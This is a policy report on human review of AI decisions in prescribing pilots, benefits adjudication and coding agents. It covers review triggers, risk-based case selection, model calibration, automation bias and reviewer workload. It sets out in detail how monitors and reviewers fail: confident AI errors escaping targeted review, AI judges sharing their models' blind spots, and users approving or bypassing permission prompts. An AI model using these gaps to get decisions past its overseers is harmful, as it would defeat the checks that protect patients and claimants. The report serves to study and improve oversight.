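The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance. But if the company can try again with 100 new cases, an AI with a true rate of 93% has about a 64% chance of passing within three attempts. Regulators can lower that chance by also counting the earlier cases, unless the company has changed the system in the meantime.

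Legion's test is much harder. To exceed 98% agreement in 250 requests, its AI can disagree with physicians on at most four. An AI with a true agreement rate of 99% would pass about 89% of the time, and one with a rate of 98% about 44%. At its reported agreement rate of 91%, Doctronic's AI would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

Legion's 98% mark may even be higher than physicians could reach. If clinicians in the Doctronic pilot agree with each other about as often as they agree with the AI, a second physician might well fall short of 98% on the same cases. A score above 98% on similar cases could then mean that reviewers were deferring to the AI. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addresses part of this problem by expecting companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often they disagree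 with each other, along with the benchmark results behind each change of phase.

#### Agreement and correctness

A high agreement rate, like a low override rate, can mean that reviewers are missing errors. If an AI gets 10% of prescriptions wrong, and a physician accepts all the correct ones but notices only half of the errors, the two agree on 95% and the AI passes Nolla's test.

Nolla's use of two physicians helps if they work separately. If each independently notices half of the errors, only a quarter of the wrong prescriptions will get both physicians' approval. They will then both agree with the AI in 92.5% of cases, below the pass mark. Most of that benefit disappears if the second physician sees the first one's approval, or if agreement by either physician counts as a pass.

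The agreement rate also depends on which cases the AI decides. An AI that escalated everything except the simplest renewals might reach nearly 100% agreement, then see its rate fall once it began handling harder cases. Regulators should therefore look at agreement and escalation rates together, and treat a sharp fall in escalations as a reason to test the AI again.

A record of no missed hard stops is also weak evidence if few patients trigger them. If only 10 of the first 100 patients are pregnant or have another excluded condition, an AI that misses a quarter of such cases still has about a 6% chance of catching all 10. Simulated patients are a better test. An AI that catches every one of 300 varied simulated cases probably misses fewer than 1% of cases like them, and no patient is at risk if it fails. Utah plans to have outside auditors stress-test the systems' guardrails, which could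 serve this purpose.

### What should restore full review

In Dodge's plan, inspectors return to full inspection after any defect. If physicians in the Doctronic pilot returned to full review after every disagreement, they would almost never leave it, so a workable rule needs narrower triggers.

#### A serious error

One serious error should be enough to restore prior review, because one error in a random 10% sample suggests about 10 among all the decisions. Physicians should restore it for all decisions until they know the cause, after which they may need it only for the affected drugs.

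Utah requires companies running pilots such as Nolla's to report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. They must then pause autonomous prescribing and return to full physician review, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office's description of the rule doesn't include the conditions for resuming autonomous prescribing.

A severe adverse event is also a narrower trigger than a serious error. If the AI prescribes an excluded cream to a pregnant patient and she throws it away, the AI has made a serious error but nobody has been hurt. Physicians must review any reported disagreement or adverse event, but reviewing one case does not restore prior review for other patients.

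The signed Doctronic agreement contains no automatic return to an earlier phase. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes that it becomes aware of, but the clause sets no deadline. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office may ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. The office may also require other safeguards or end the agreement at any time. It could therefore order full review after a serious error, but it doesn't have to. The state's summary of the Legion agreement doesn't mention an automatic return either.

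#### A model update or a new drug

A change to the model should also trigger new checks, because the old version built the record. Neither the signed Doctronic agreement nor the state's description of the Nolla pilot lists an update as a reason to restore full review. Doctronic proposes to train the AI on clinical outcomes and to update its clinical guidelines regularly. Physicians could therefore test one system in the first phase and sample a rather different one a year later. Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher whose commentary TechTarget describes, warns of such "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change a tool after its adoption and the changes do not receive the same scrutiny.

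Restarting the reviews after every update would be excessive. A company that handles 200 renewals a month and updates its model monthly would never complete 250 reviews of one version. It could instead run each new version on past cases that physicians have already judged. If the new version decides 1,238 of 1,250 cases as before, physicians need to look again at only the other 12. This checks how the AI decides but not how it interviews patients, since the stored answers are to the old version's questions. Physicians would still have to review some live decisions before they took effect.

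Doctronic's newer threshold requires a separate record for each new medication group, but perhaps not for a new drug added to a group that has already advanced. A sensible rule would require a separate run of prior reviews for each added drug, and a longer run for drugs that can do more harm.

#### A gradual decline

Performance can also worsen without a serious error or an update, so the operator can set a limit on disagreements in the monthly sample. Suppose physicians normally disagree with 5% of decisions and review a random 100 each month. If full review resumes whenever a sample has 10 or more disagreements, a false alarm will occur about once every three years. If the true disagreement rate doubles to 10%, full review will resume after about two months on average. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

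All of these triggers require reviewers to be available when needed. If an AI handles 5,000 renewals a month and each review takes five minutes, reviewing a 10% sample takes about 42 physician hours a month and reviewing everything takes about 417. A company with only enough physicians for sampling couldn't restore full review without making patients wait, and some would run out of medicine they take every day. Regulators could require the company to keep extra physicians on call before it reduces review. During a backlog, physicians could check the riskiest drugs first, and the company could limit the other renewals to 30 days so that a physician would see those patients' next requests sooner.

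## How cases are selected for review by risk

When reviewers can't check everything, they can start with the decisions most likely to be wrong. In this kind of targeted review, each decision gets a score for how likely it is to be right, and a person reviews those that score below a threshold chosen by the operator. The rest stand without review. The score can come from a statistical model trained on past errors, from the AI's own stated confidence, or from a second AI that checks the first.

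Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction, because the model answers only when its score is high enough. A related method, learning to defer, also accounts for the human reviewer's performance. Suppose an AI reads blurred forms correctly 60% of the time and a clerk does so 55% of the time. Selective prediction would probably escalate those forms, but learning to defer would leave them with the AI. Shen (2026) notes in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that learning to defer requires expert labels and retraining, which may be impossible for an operator that only rents access to a model.

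In this report, "coverage" means the share of cases that people review, but papers in this field use it for the share that the model decides without review. One of Shen's thresholds has a coverage of 43.6%, so a person would have to review the other 56.4%. "95% coverage" in a contract could therefore mean that people review 95% of cases or only 5%.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers start with the least confident decisions, recognise every error they see, and cost $15 per review. The results might look like this:

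| Share escalated | Errors caught | Errors left | Review cost per additional error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 60 | $188 |
| 15% | 70 | 30 | $500 |
| 30% | 84 | 16 | $1,607 |
| 50% | 93 | 7 | $3,333 |

Reviewing a random 15% of cases would catch only about 15 errors. Selecting cases by risk would catch more, but each increase in review catches fewer errors per dollar because the cases most likely to be wrong are already being reviewed. If a wrong decision costs $1,000, the operator should escalate about 15% of cases, since raising that to 30% would cost about $1,600 for each additional error caught.

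The threshold often depends on the number of reviewers. An operator with enough staff for 1,500 reviews a month selects the 1,500 decisions with the lowest confidence scores. This keeps the workload steady, but the number of errors that review misses can vary. If a confusing new application form doubles the number of errors, reviewers still see 1,500 decisions. With a fixed threshold, reviewers would get more cases if the AI's confidence fell, and the operator would need extra staff.

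An operator can also choose a threshold based on the error rate it is willing to accept. In Shen's method, the operator runs the model on 200 questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, it counts the errors among the answers the model would keep and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. It then uses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit, or escalates everything if there is none. Shen tested 11 small open models on two sets of questions, making 22 combinations. Only three had a threshold that met a 20% error limit, and none met a 10% limit, partly because 200 questions are too few to demonstrate a low error rate. The operator has to repeat this process for each type of task.

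A system may catch a high share of errors simply because it sends many cases to review. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested systems that predict the outcomes of human rights cases and escalate uncertain ones. The best version escalated 96.3% of its would-be errors, but its other results imply that it also escalated about 84% of all cases, since its automatic decisions were 96.8% accurate and only 0.5% of all cases were both decided automatically and wrong. By the same arithmetic, an untuned version escalated about 73% of cases and 72% of the errors, no better than choosing cases at random.

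### Whether a model's stated confidence finds its errors

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model how confident it is. Its answer can be useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. The answer can also be useful if the model ranks well, meaning that its wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than its right ones, even if all the numbers are too high. An operator with a fixed review budget needs only good ranking, because it reviews the cases with the lowest scores regardless of the exact numbers.

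AUROC is a common measure of ranking. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that a value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, while 0.5 is no better than guessing. Shen proves that rescaling the confidence scores to improve calibration does not change the AUROC as long as their order stays the same.

A model can be good at estimating its overall success rate but poor at telling which of its answers are likely to be right, or vice versa. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model for its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 10%. Its estimates still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 5% of the problems it rated in the 50s and three of the eight it rated in the 80s. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken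 young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found nearly the reverse. The leading models of July 2026 were close to calibrated on average, but their mean confidence was at most 12.4 percentage points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. For most of the models tested in June, it was almost the same on both.

Overconfidence matters more when the review threshold is fixed. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Average confidence was 88%, but accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and often underconfident on easy ones, so a threshold chosen using easy cases would let too many hard ones through without review.

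Newer models vary a great deal. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated probabilities. Five models did worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% on every answer. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did about as well as a human tester with internet access, and Opus's confidence clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

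The same confidence threshold can work very differently for two models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had leading models answer 41 questions, three times each, by searching a folder of invented financial documents. If people had reviewed every answer with a stated confidence below 90%, they would have checked five of 123 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught four of its 26 errors. For Anthropic's Fable 5, they would have checked 37 of the 118 answers that came with a confidence figure and caught 14 of 23 errors. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for most of the errors this review would have missed.

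These error counts are probably too high, because Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some correct answers that were worded differently from the answer key. Across six models, 72% of the answers it marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more. Provisional rescoring lowered that to about 50%, so reviewing only answers with a stated confidence below 80 would still miss a large share of the errors.

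Operators with deeper access to a model can also select cases using the probabilities it assigns to words or its internal state. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the stated confidence of several older models was above 80% whether their answers were right or wrong. The probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, on financial questions. With enough reviewers to check 20% of answers, selecting by scores based on the model's output caught 7–25% of its confident errors, while selecting by probes caught 26–40%. Random selection would catch about 20%.

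### Scores based on past reviews

Reviewers' earlier corrections can be a better guide to which cases need review than the model's confidence. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to determine, from the treatment histories of 136 cancer patients, whether each change of drugs began a new line of therapy (a new stage of treatment). Clinicians had already judged the same cases.

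Their method groups similar drug changes and estimates the chance that the AI's decision is wrong from how often clinicians have overturned that kind of decision:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{e + 4\pi}{n + 4}$$

Here *n* is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have reviewed, *e* is the number they overturned, and *π* is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians judge that kind of change. The starting estimate counts as much as four reviews. If it is 50% and clinicians then overturn two of 16 decisions, the estimated chance of error falls to (2 + 2)/20 = 20%. Clinicians next review the patients whose decisions are most likely to include an error, and the results update the estimates.

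In simulations, clinicians who selected patients at random had to review 82% of them to reduce the share of the cohort with an uncorrected error to 5%. Selecting patients by the model's stated confidence lowered the required review to 62%, and the new method lowered it to 45%. Even selecting only patients with known errors required reviewing 30%, because the AI had made at least one mistake in so many histories.

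The method worked partly because the errors were concentrated in a few kinds of case. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 9% of the total but 34% of the errors, while switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the total but only 5% of the errors. An operator with similar records could start with a simple rule, such as escalating every transplant case. But reviewers keep reviewing the kinds of case that already look doubtful, so the estimates for other kinds rest on less evidence.

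### AI judges as first reviewers

An operator can also have a second AI check every decision and send only the suspicious ones to people. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes several layers of checking for medical use. Cheap models sort the cases, mid-priced models look for problems, the strongest models examine the cases those flag, and people see only the high-risk or unresolved ones. The proposal's main concern is false alarms. If the second AI flags 80 of the 100 errors in the earlier example and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, people review 179 cases. If it wrongly flags 10%, they review 1,070 to catch the same 80 errors.

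An AI judge that accepts its own verdict when confident and escalates other cases needs a confidence threshold, and setting it well requires cases with known answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested such a judge paired with a stronger model, GPT-6. With 96 labelled cases for setting the threshold, the judge typically escalated 32% of cases, and the error rate was 5.2%. With 384 labelled cases, it escalated only 13%, and the error rate fell to 2.9%. Having people carefully label a few hundred cases at the start can therefore greatly reduce the number of reviews needed later.

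A model judge helps least with errors that it would make itself. Sánchez found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by a majority of the models under the original scoring and 14% under the provisional rescoring. The size of the overlap is uncertain, but the errors were positively correlated under both scorings. Judges can also be overconfident. When Michael and colleagues asked models to rate supplied answers, half of which were deliberately false, the models were too sure that the answers were correct.

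An AI judge does not add to review coverage as defined here, because no person examines the decisions it passes. If a judge checks all 10,000 decisions and sends 179 to people, review coverage is 1.8%.

### Why targeted review needs a random sample beside it

In the earlier example, escalating the least confident 15% catches 70 of the 100 errors. The other 30 are among the 8,500 decisions that the AI made confidently. Reviewers record 70 errors in 1,500 cases, and their records would be the same whether the remaining decisions contained no errors or 300.

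If the operator also reviews a random 5% of the 8,500 decisions, or 425, reviewers will find about 1.5 errors in an average month, and none in about one month out of five. Finding two errors would give an estimate of about 40 in the whole group, but even if reviewers find none, there could still be about 60.

The random sample can also reveal changes that targeted review misses. Suppose a model update causes the AI to make 60 more high-confidence errors a month. Reviewers of the escalated cases still find 70 errors in 1,500, so the AI appears to be working as before. In the random sample, the average number of errors rises from 1.5 to 4.5.

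Reviewers are slow to find confident errors. If 10 of these errors each month share a cause, such as a misread box on a new form, a reviewer will see the first after about two months on average. If reviewers need to see three before they recognise a pattern, that takes six months, by which time the system has made 60 wrong decisions. The operator can sample more heavily just above the threshold, where errors are probably more common, as long as every decision still has some chance of being selected.

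Random review should have its own guaranteed number of cases. Otherwise a manager with a backlog will be tempted to cut it first, because it finds one error in about 280 reviews, compared with one in about 21 for targeted review. German tax law offers some protection by requiring random selection alongside flagging.

### Half of all disability awards in the United States

US Social Security has long used risk to choose which cases fill a fixed review quota. State agencies decide whether applicants for federal disability benefits are disabled. People make these decisions, so the programme shows how selection by risk works but provides no evidence about AI accuracy. Section 221 of the Social Security Act, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Disability Determinations*, requires the federal agency to review at least half of the awards that states make on applications for disability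 insurance, before anyone acts on them. Where feasible, it must choose those "most likely to be incorrect". A similar 50% rule covers adults who apply for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a benefit for people with low incomes.

According to legislative notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, the quota was higher, at 65%, before a 1990 amendment, and the old text did not require the agency to choose the riskiest cases. Congress in effect accepted fewer reviews in return for better targeting.

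According to the Social Security Administration's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026), a predictive model now identifies the awards most likely to be wrong, and the agency draws a random sample from that group. A separate programme of quality reviews measures the state agencies' accuracy.

In the 2024 fiscal year, federal reviewers checked 354,496 of 691,173 disability awards (51.3%) before they took effect, according to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. They returned 4.1% of those to the states for correction, and the agency expected 1.6% to become denials.

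The model picks riskier awards for review, so the 1.6% is not the error rate for all awards, and accuracy across all awards is probably higher than in the reviewed group. The agency's own report says that reviewers found no deficiency in 98.3% of "all" favourable disability insurance decisions, but that figure appears to be the share of reviewed decisions whose outcome will stand. Reviewers returned more than 4% of the decisions they examined.

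The agency estimates that the year's reviews will save the federal government $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, or about $12 for every dollar spent, including the cost of appeals. For cases involving only SSI, the figure is about $3. These averages don't show whether 50% is the right quota. If the model ranks awards well, the last reviews needed to reach the quota save much less than the first, and some of the SSI reviews may cost more than they save. Publishing the results by risk score would let Congress see at what score reviews no longer save more than they cost.

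The quota also protects the government's money more than it protects applicants. The agency may use a similar model to select denials for review, but no minimum applies. States must correct the mistakes found in these reviews, though they don't count against the states' accuracy scores. A wrongly denied applicant whose case the model doesn't select has to appeal.

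## How many errors human reviewers catch

Selecting cases by risk puts more errors in front of reviewers, but the reviewers still have to recognise them. The share of all errors that review stops is

$$S = q \times d$$

where *q* is the share of the AI's errors that reach a reviewer and *d* is the detection rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 100 wrong. If people review everything but have time to recognise only half of the errors, they stop 50. If they instead review the riskiest 20% of decisions, which contain 80 of the errors, the same staff can spend five times as long on each case. If that raises their detection rate to 90%, they stop 72. Reviewing everything would do better only if reviewers could recognise more than 72% of errors at the faster pace.

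Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If they reverse 1% of the correct decisions they see, reviewing everything creates 99 errors and stops 50, so the public would be better off without review. Reviewing only the riskiest 20% creates about 19 errors and stops 72. An operator therefore needs to know both how often its reviewers recognise errors and how often they reverse correct decisions.

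### Deference to AI advice

Automation bias lowers the detection rate even among people trained to resist it. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the error-free group.

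These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with faulty advice got about 62% of the altered cases right. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice, and the trial can't separate that from the harm of following bad advice.

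In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians, nearly all dermatologists, each answer 16 multiple-choice questions alone. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

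When physicians thought that none of the cited sources supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the more persuasive citations may have accompanied harder questions. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that reviewers will catch errors by checking the AI's sources.

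The published counts also show how these physicians would have done as reviewers of CORA's decisions. They imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions:

| When CORA was wrong | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was right alone and kept that answer | 31 | 34% |
| Physician was right alone but gave it up | 17 | 18% |
| Physician was already wrong alone | 44 | 48% |

Lack of knowledge therefore accounted for more of the missed errors than deference did. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's errors but ended up with wrong answers in 67 of the 644 decisions that CORA got right. They would have scored higher, at 87.5%, by accepting every answer. Examination questions favour an AI, though, because the physician can't examine a patient or draw on information that the question leaves out. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a separate randomised trial, by Everett and colleagues, in which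 clinicians working with AI did better than clinicians using conventional resources but not clearly better than the AI alone.

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even very experienced reviewers can miss many of them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check.

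Human review works much better in some other settings. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. Cardiologists overseeing the model identified most fabrications, but the 6.5% would not include any that nobody noticed.

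The speech-recognition result probably depends partly on what the reviewer knows. A doctor who was in the room can compare the note with the conversation, while a dermatologist reading CORA's answer has to know the answer already or trust the sources. *For the record* warns that omissions are hard to spot even for that doctor, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page. The speech-recognition errors were also very common, which keeps reviewers looking for them.

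### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Suppose an odd feature, such as an unusual dose, appears in 90% of wrong decisions and 2% of correct ones. If the AI gets one decision in 10 wrong, a decision with that feature is wrong 83% of the time. If the AI gets one in 1,000 wrong, the figure is about 4%. A reviewer who investigates the feature will then find nothing about 96% of the time, and will learn to ignore it. Ignoring it is a mistake if the decision could cause a $50,000 loss, because a 4% chance of such a loss justifies a good deal of checking. But reviewers usually see right away that a check was wasted, and usually get no feedback when they miss an error.

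Coding agents provide the clearest evidence. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before each command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

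Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so adding a human approver would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for many users, so it has an interest in these results. The testers also had no codebase of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than programmers at work. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The decline over a session could reflect fatigue, growing trust or differences between people with long and short sessions. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes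 changes to production systems.

People probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so trials that put errors in half of the cases probably overstate how well reviewers catch rare ones. Review can also become less useful as the AI improves. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and reviewers' detection rate falls from 60% to 20% because they see so few errors. The share of decisions with an uncorrected error would still drop, from 2% to 0.8%, but reviewers would catch two errors per 1,000 reviews instead of 30, for the same cost.

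### Time per case and workload

In 2023, ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to deny payment for tests and procedures that didn't match an approved diagnosis. Company doctors signed the denials in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said that 50 took about 10 seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 75 full-time doctors over those two months.

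Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for relatively low-cost procedures. On a separate page, Cigna says that 94% of the claims checked this way are paid automatically, that the denials are under 1% of its total claims, and that the software matches codes without using AI or algorithms. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports that claims with a mismatched code go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time. A judge later ruled partly for the company, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

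Cigna's figures show that denials were a small share of its claims, but they don't show that a doctor had time to consider each one. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone disagree with the result. A law that lets only clinicians deny claims could lead to the same kind of sign-off unless it also regulates how they review claims.

Giving each case more time has a cost too, because reviewers then see fewer cases. Suppose reviewers need three minutes to read a file before they can spot anything, and every two minutes after that reveal half of the remaining errors. If 1% of decisions are wrong, 100 hours of review would give these results:

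| Minutes per file | Files reviewed | Detection rate | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 7 | 857 | 75% | 6.4 |
| 9 | 667 | 88% | 5.8 |

The best pace in this invented example is about seven minutes per case. Checking more cases quickly makes sense when reviewers can start spotting errors immediately, as in the 60-second rescreen of cervical smears. But if they have to read a history first, any review shorter than the reading time is wasted. Operators can find the right pace only by measuring how detection changes with review time, and few seem to have done so.

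Software companies have run into the same limit as AI writes more of their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief wanted to double their output with AI. Developers submit code as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the code is added to the product. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

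The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The typical reviewer still made about three commented reviews a month but approved twice as many pull requests without comment as before. By these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests in total, but the number of pull requests grew faster.

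The company didn't see an obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden decline, but point out that such measures miss many defects. For example, developers wouldn't reverse a change because of a security hole that nobody has found.

Review rates vary more among open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI involvement, and that the rate for those with it differed by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most human-AI co-written pull requests without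 explicit review, and approved those from outsiders faster than those from core members.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that ineffective review does harm of its own. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. People can't perform the oversight that the policies expect, and as a result the policies legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them and create a false sense of security. An agency can defend a bad benefits algorithm by pointing to the official who signs each decision, then blame that official when something goes wrong. Workload makes this worse. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*.

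Green proposes making institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

One reply is that detection rates depend on working conditions. People who catch 14% of dangerous commands in a stream of permission requests may catch most errors in a note about a conversation they took part in. That is a good reason to keep human review, which Green doesn't suggest abandoning. It also supports his demand for evidence, since nobody can tell from a policy's wording which kind of review an agency will get.

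Another reply is that approving a system in advance can't stop a particular mistake later. An agency might properly justify an algorithm that is wrong 1% of the time, and people would still lose benefits they were entitled to. A reviewer is sometimes the only person who can prevent that. But a reviewer who catches few errors may not be worth the money. At a detection rate of 13.6%, reviewing the $50,000 decision in the earlier example is worth only $6.80, less than half the cost of the review.

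The value of human review depends on what the agency would do without it. If the agency would use the algorithm anyway, stopping 14 of 100 errors is better than stopping none. If the algorithm is approved because of the promise of human review, the other 86 errors partly result from that promise, though officials deciding alone would have made mistakes too. Green's argument is therefore strongest for systems that an agency could not have defended without human review. For those systems, evidence of the detection rate should come before approval.

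### Remedies and the evidence for them

#### Planted errors

An operator can measure what share of errors reviewers catch by slipping cases with known errors into their ordinary work. Anthropic's vendor did this safely by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving a planted case ran nothing dangerous. A benefits office could similarly set its software to hold back every planted decision, even if a reviewer approved it.

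Dividing the share of real decisions that reviewers correctly overturn by their detection rate (the share of the AI's errors they catch) gives an estimate of the AI's true error rate. The override rate alone can't provide this estimate.

Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if those errors resemble real ones. An operator that writes its own test could choose mistakes that anyone would notice. An outside auditor could instead base the planted errors on ones the AI has made before, including omissions and mistakes with convincing citations, and report each kind separately. The estimate is also less precise when fewer errors are planted. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 71% and 87%. If one reviewer catches 8 of 10, the range is about 49% to 94%, which is too wide to judge that person fairly.

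Planted errors might also make reviewers more alert, because reviewers would encounter errors more often. The physician trials and Anthropic's experiment used planted errors to measure performance and did not test this effect.

#### Workload caps

The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is only suggestive. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, and reviewers in He and colleagues' study handled their extra load mostly with silent approvals. Neither study randomly assigned people to different workloads. A cap would help if reviewers miss errors because they are tired or rushed, but much less if they have learned to trust the AI.

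Asking for fewer, larger decisions may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run single commands. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it contains an error, but the difference suggests that they read plans. Too many requests can also lead people to switch off review. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking before it ran shell commands.

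#### Judgement before the AI's answer

If reviewers record their own decision before seeing the AI's, the AI can't influence that initial decision. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, but they still abandoned about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. No group saw CORA's answer first, so the study can't show how much the step helped. Everett and colleagues found improvements both when the AI gave the first opinion and when it gave the second, so the order may matter less than expected.

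The written record is still useful because it lets an auditor see whether a reviewer missed an error through lack of knowledge, which calls for a better-qualified reviewer, or recognised the error and then deferred to the AI. If reviewers decide every case from scratch, they lose most of the time saved by using AI, so operators could require this only for decisions with severe consequences and for a random sample of the others.

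#### Warnings and explanations

Explaining an AI's recommendations to reviewers does not reliably help them catch its errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Warning reviewers about a particular case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a rating and traffic-light colour based on the average judgement of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points.

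The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we don't know which of them helped. The other models may also make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, and a green light on a wrong answer could make reviewers even less likely to question it, as a convincing citation did in Chanda and colleagues' study.

#### Independence and power to overrule

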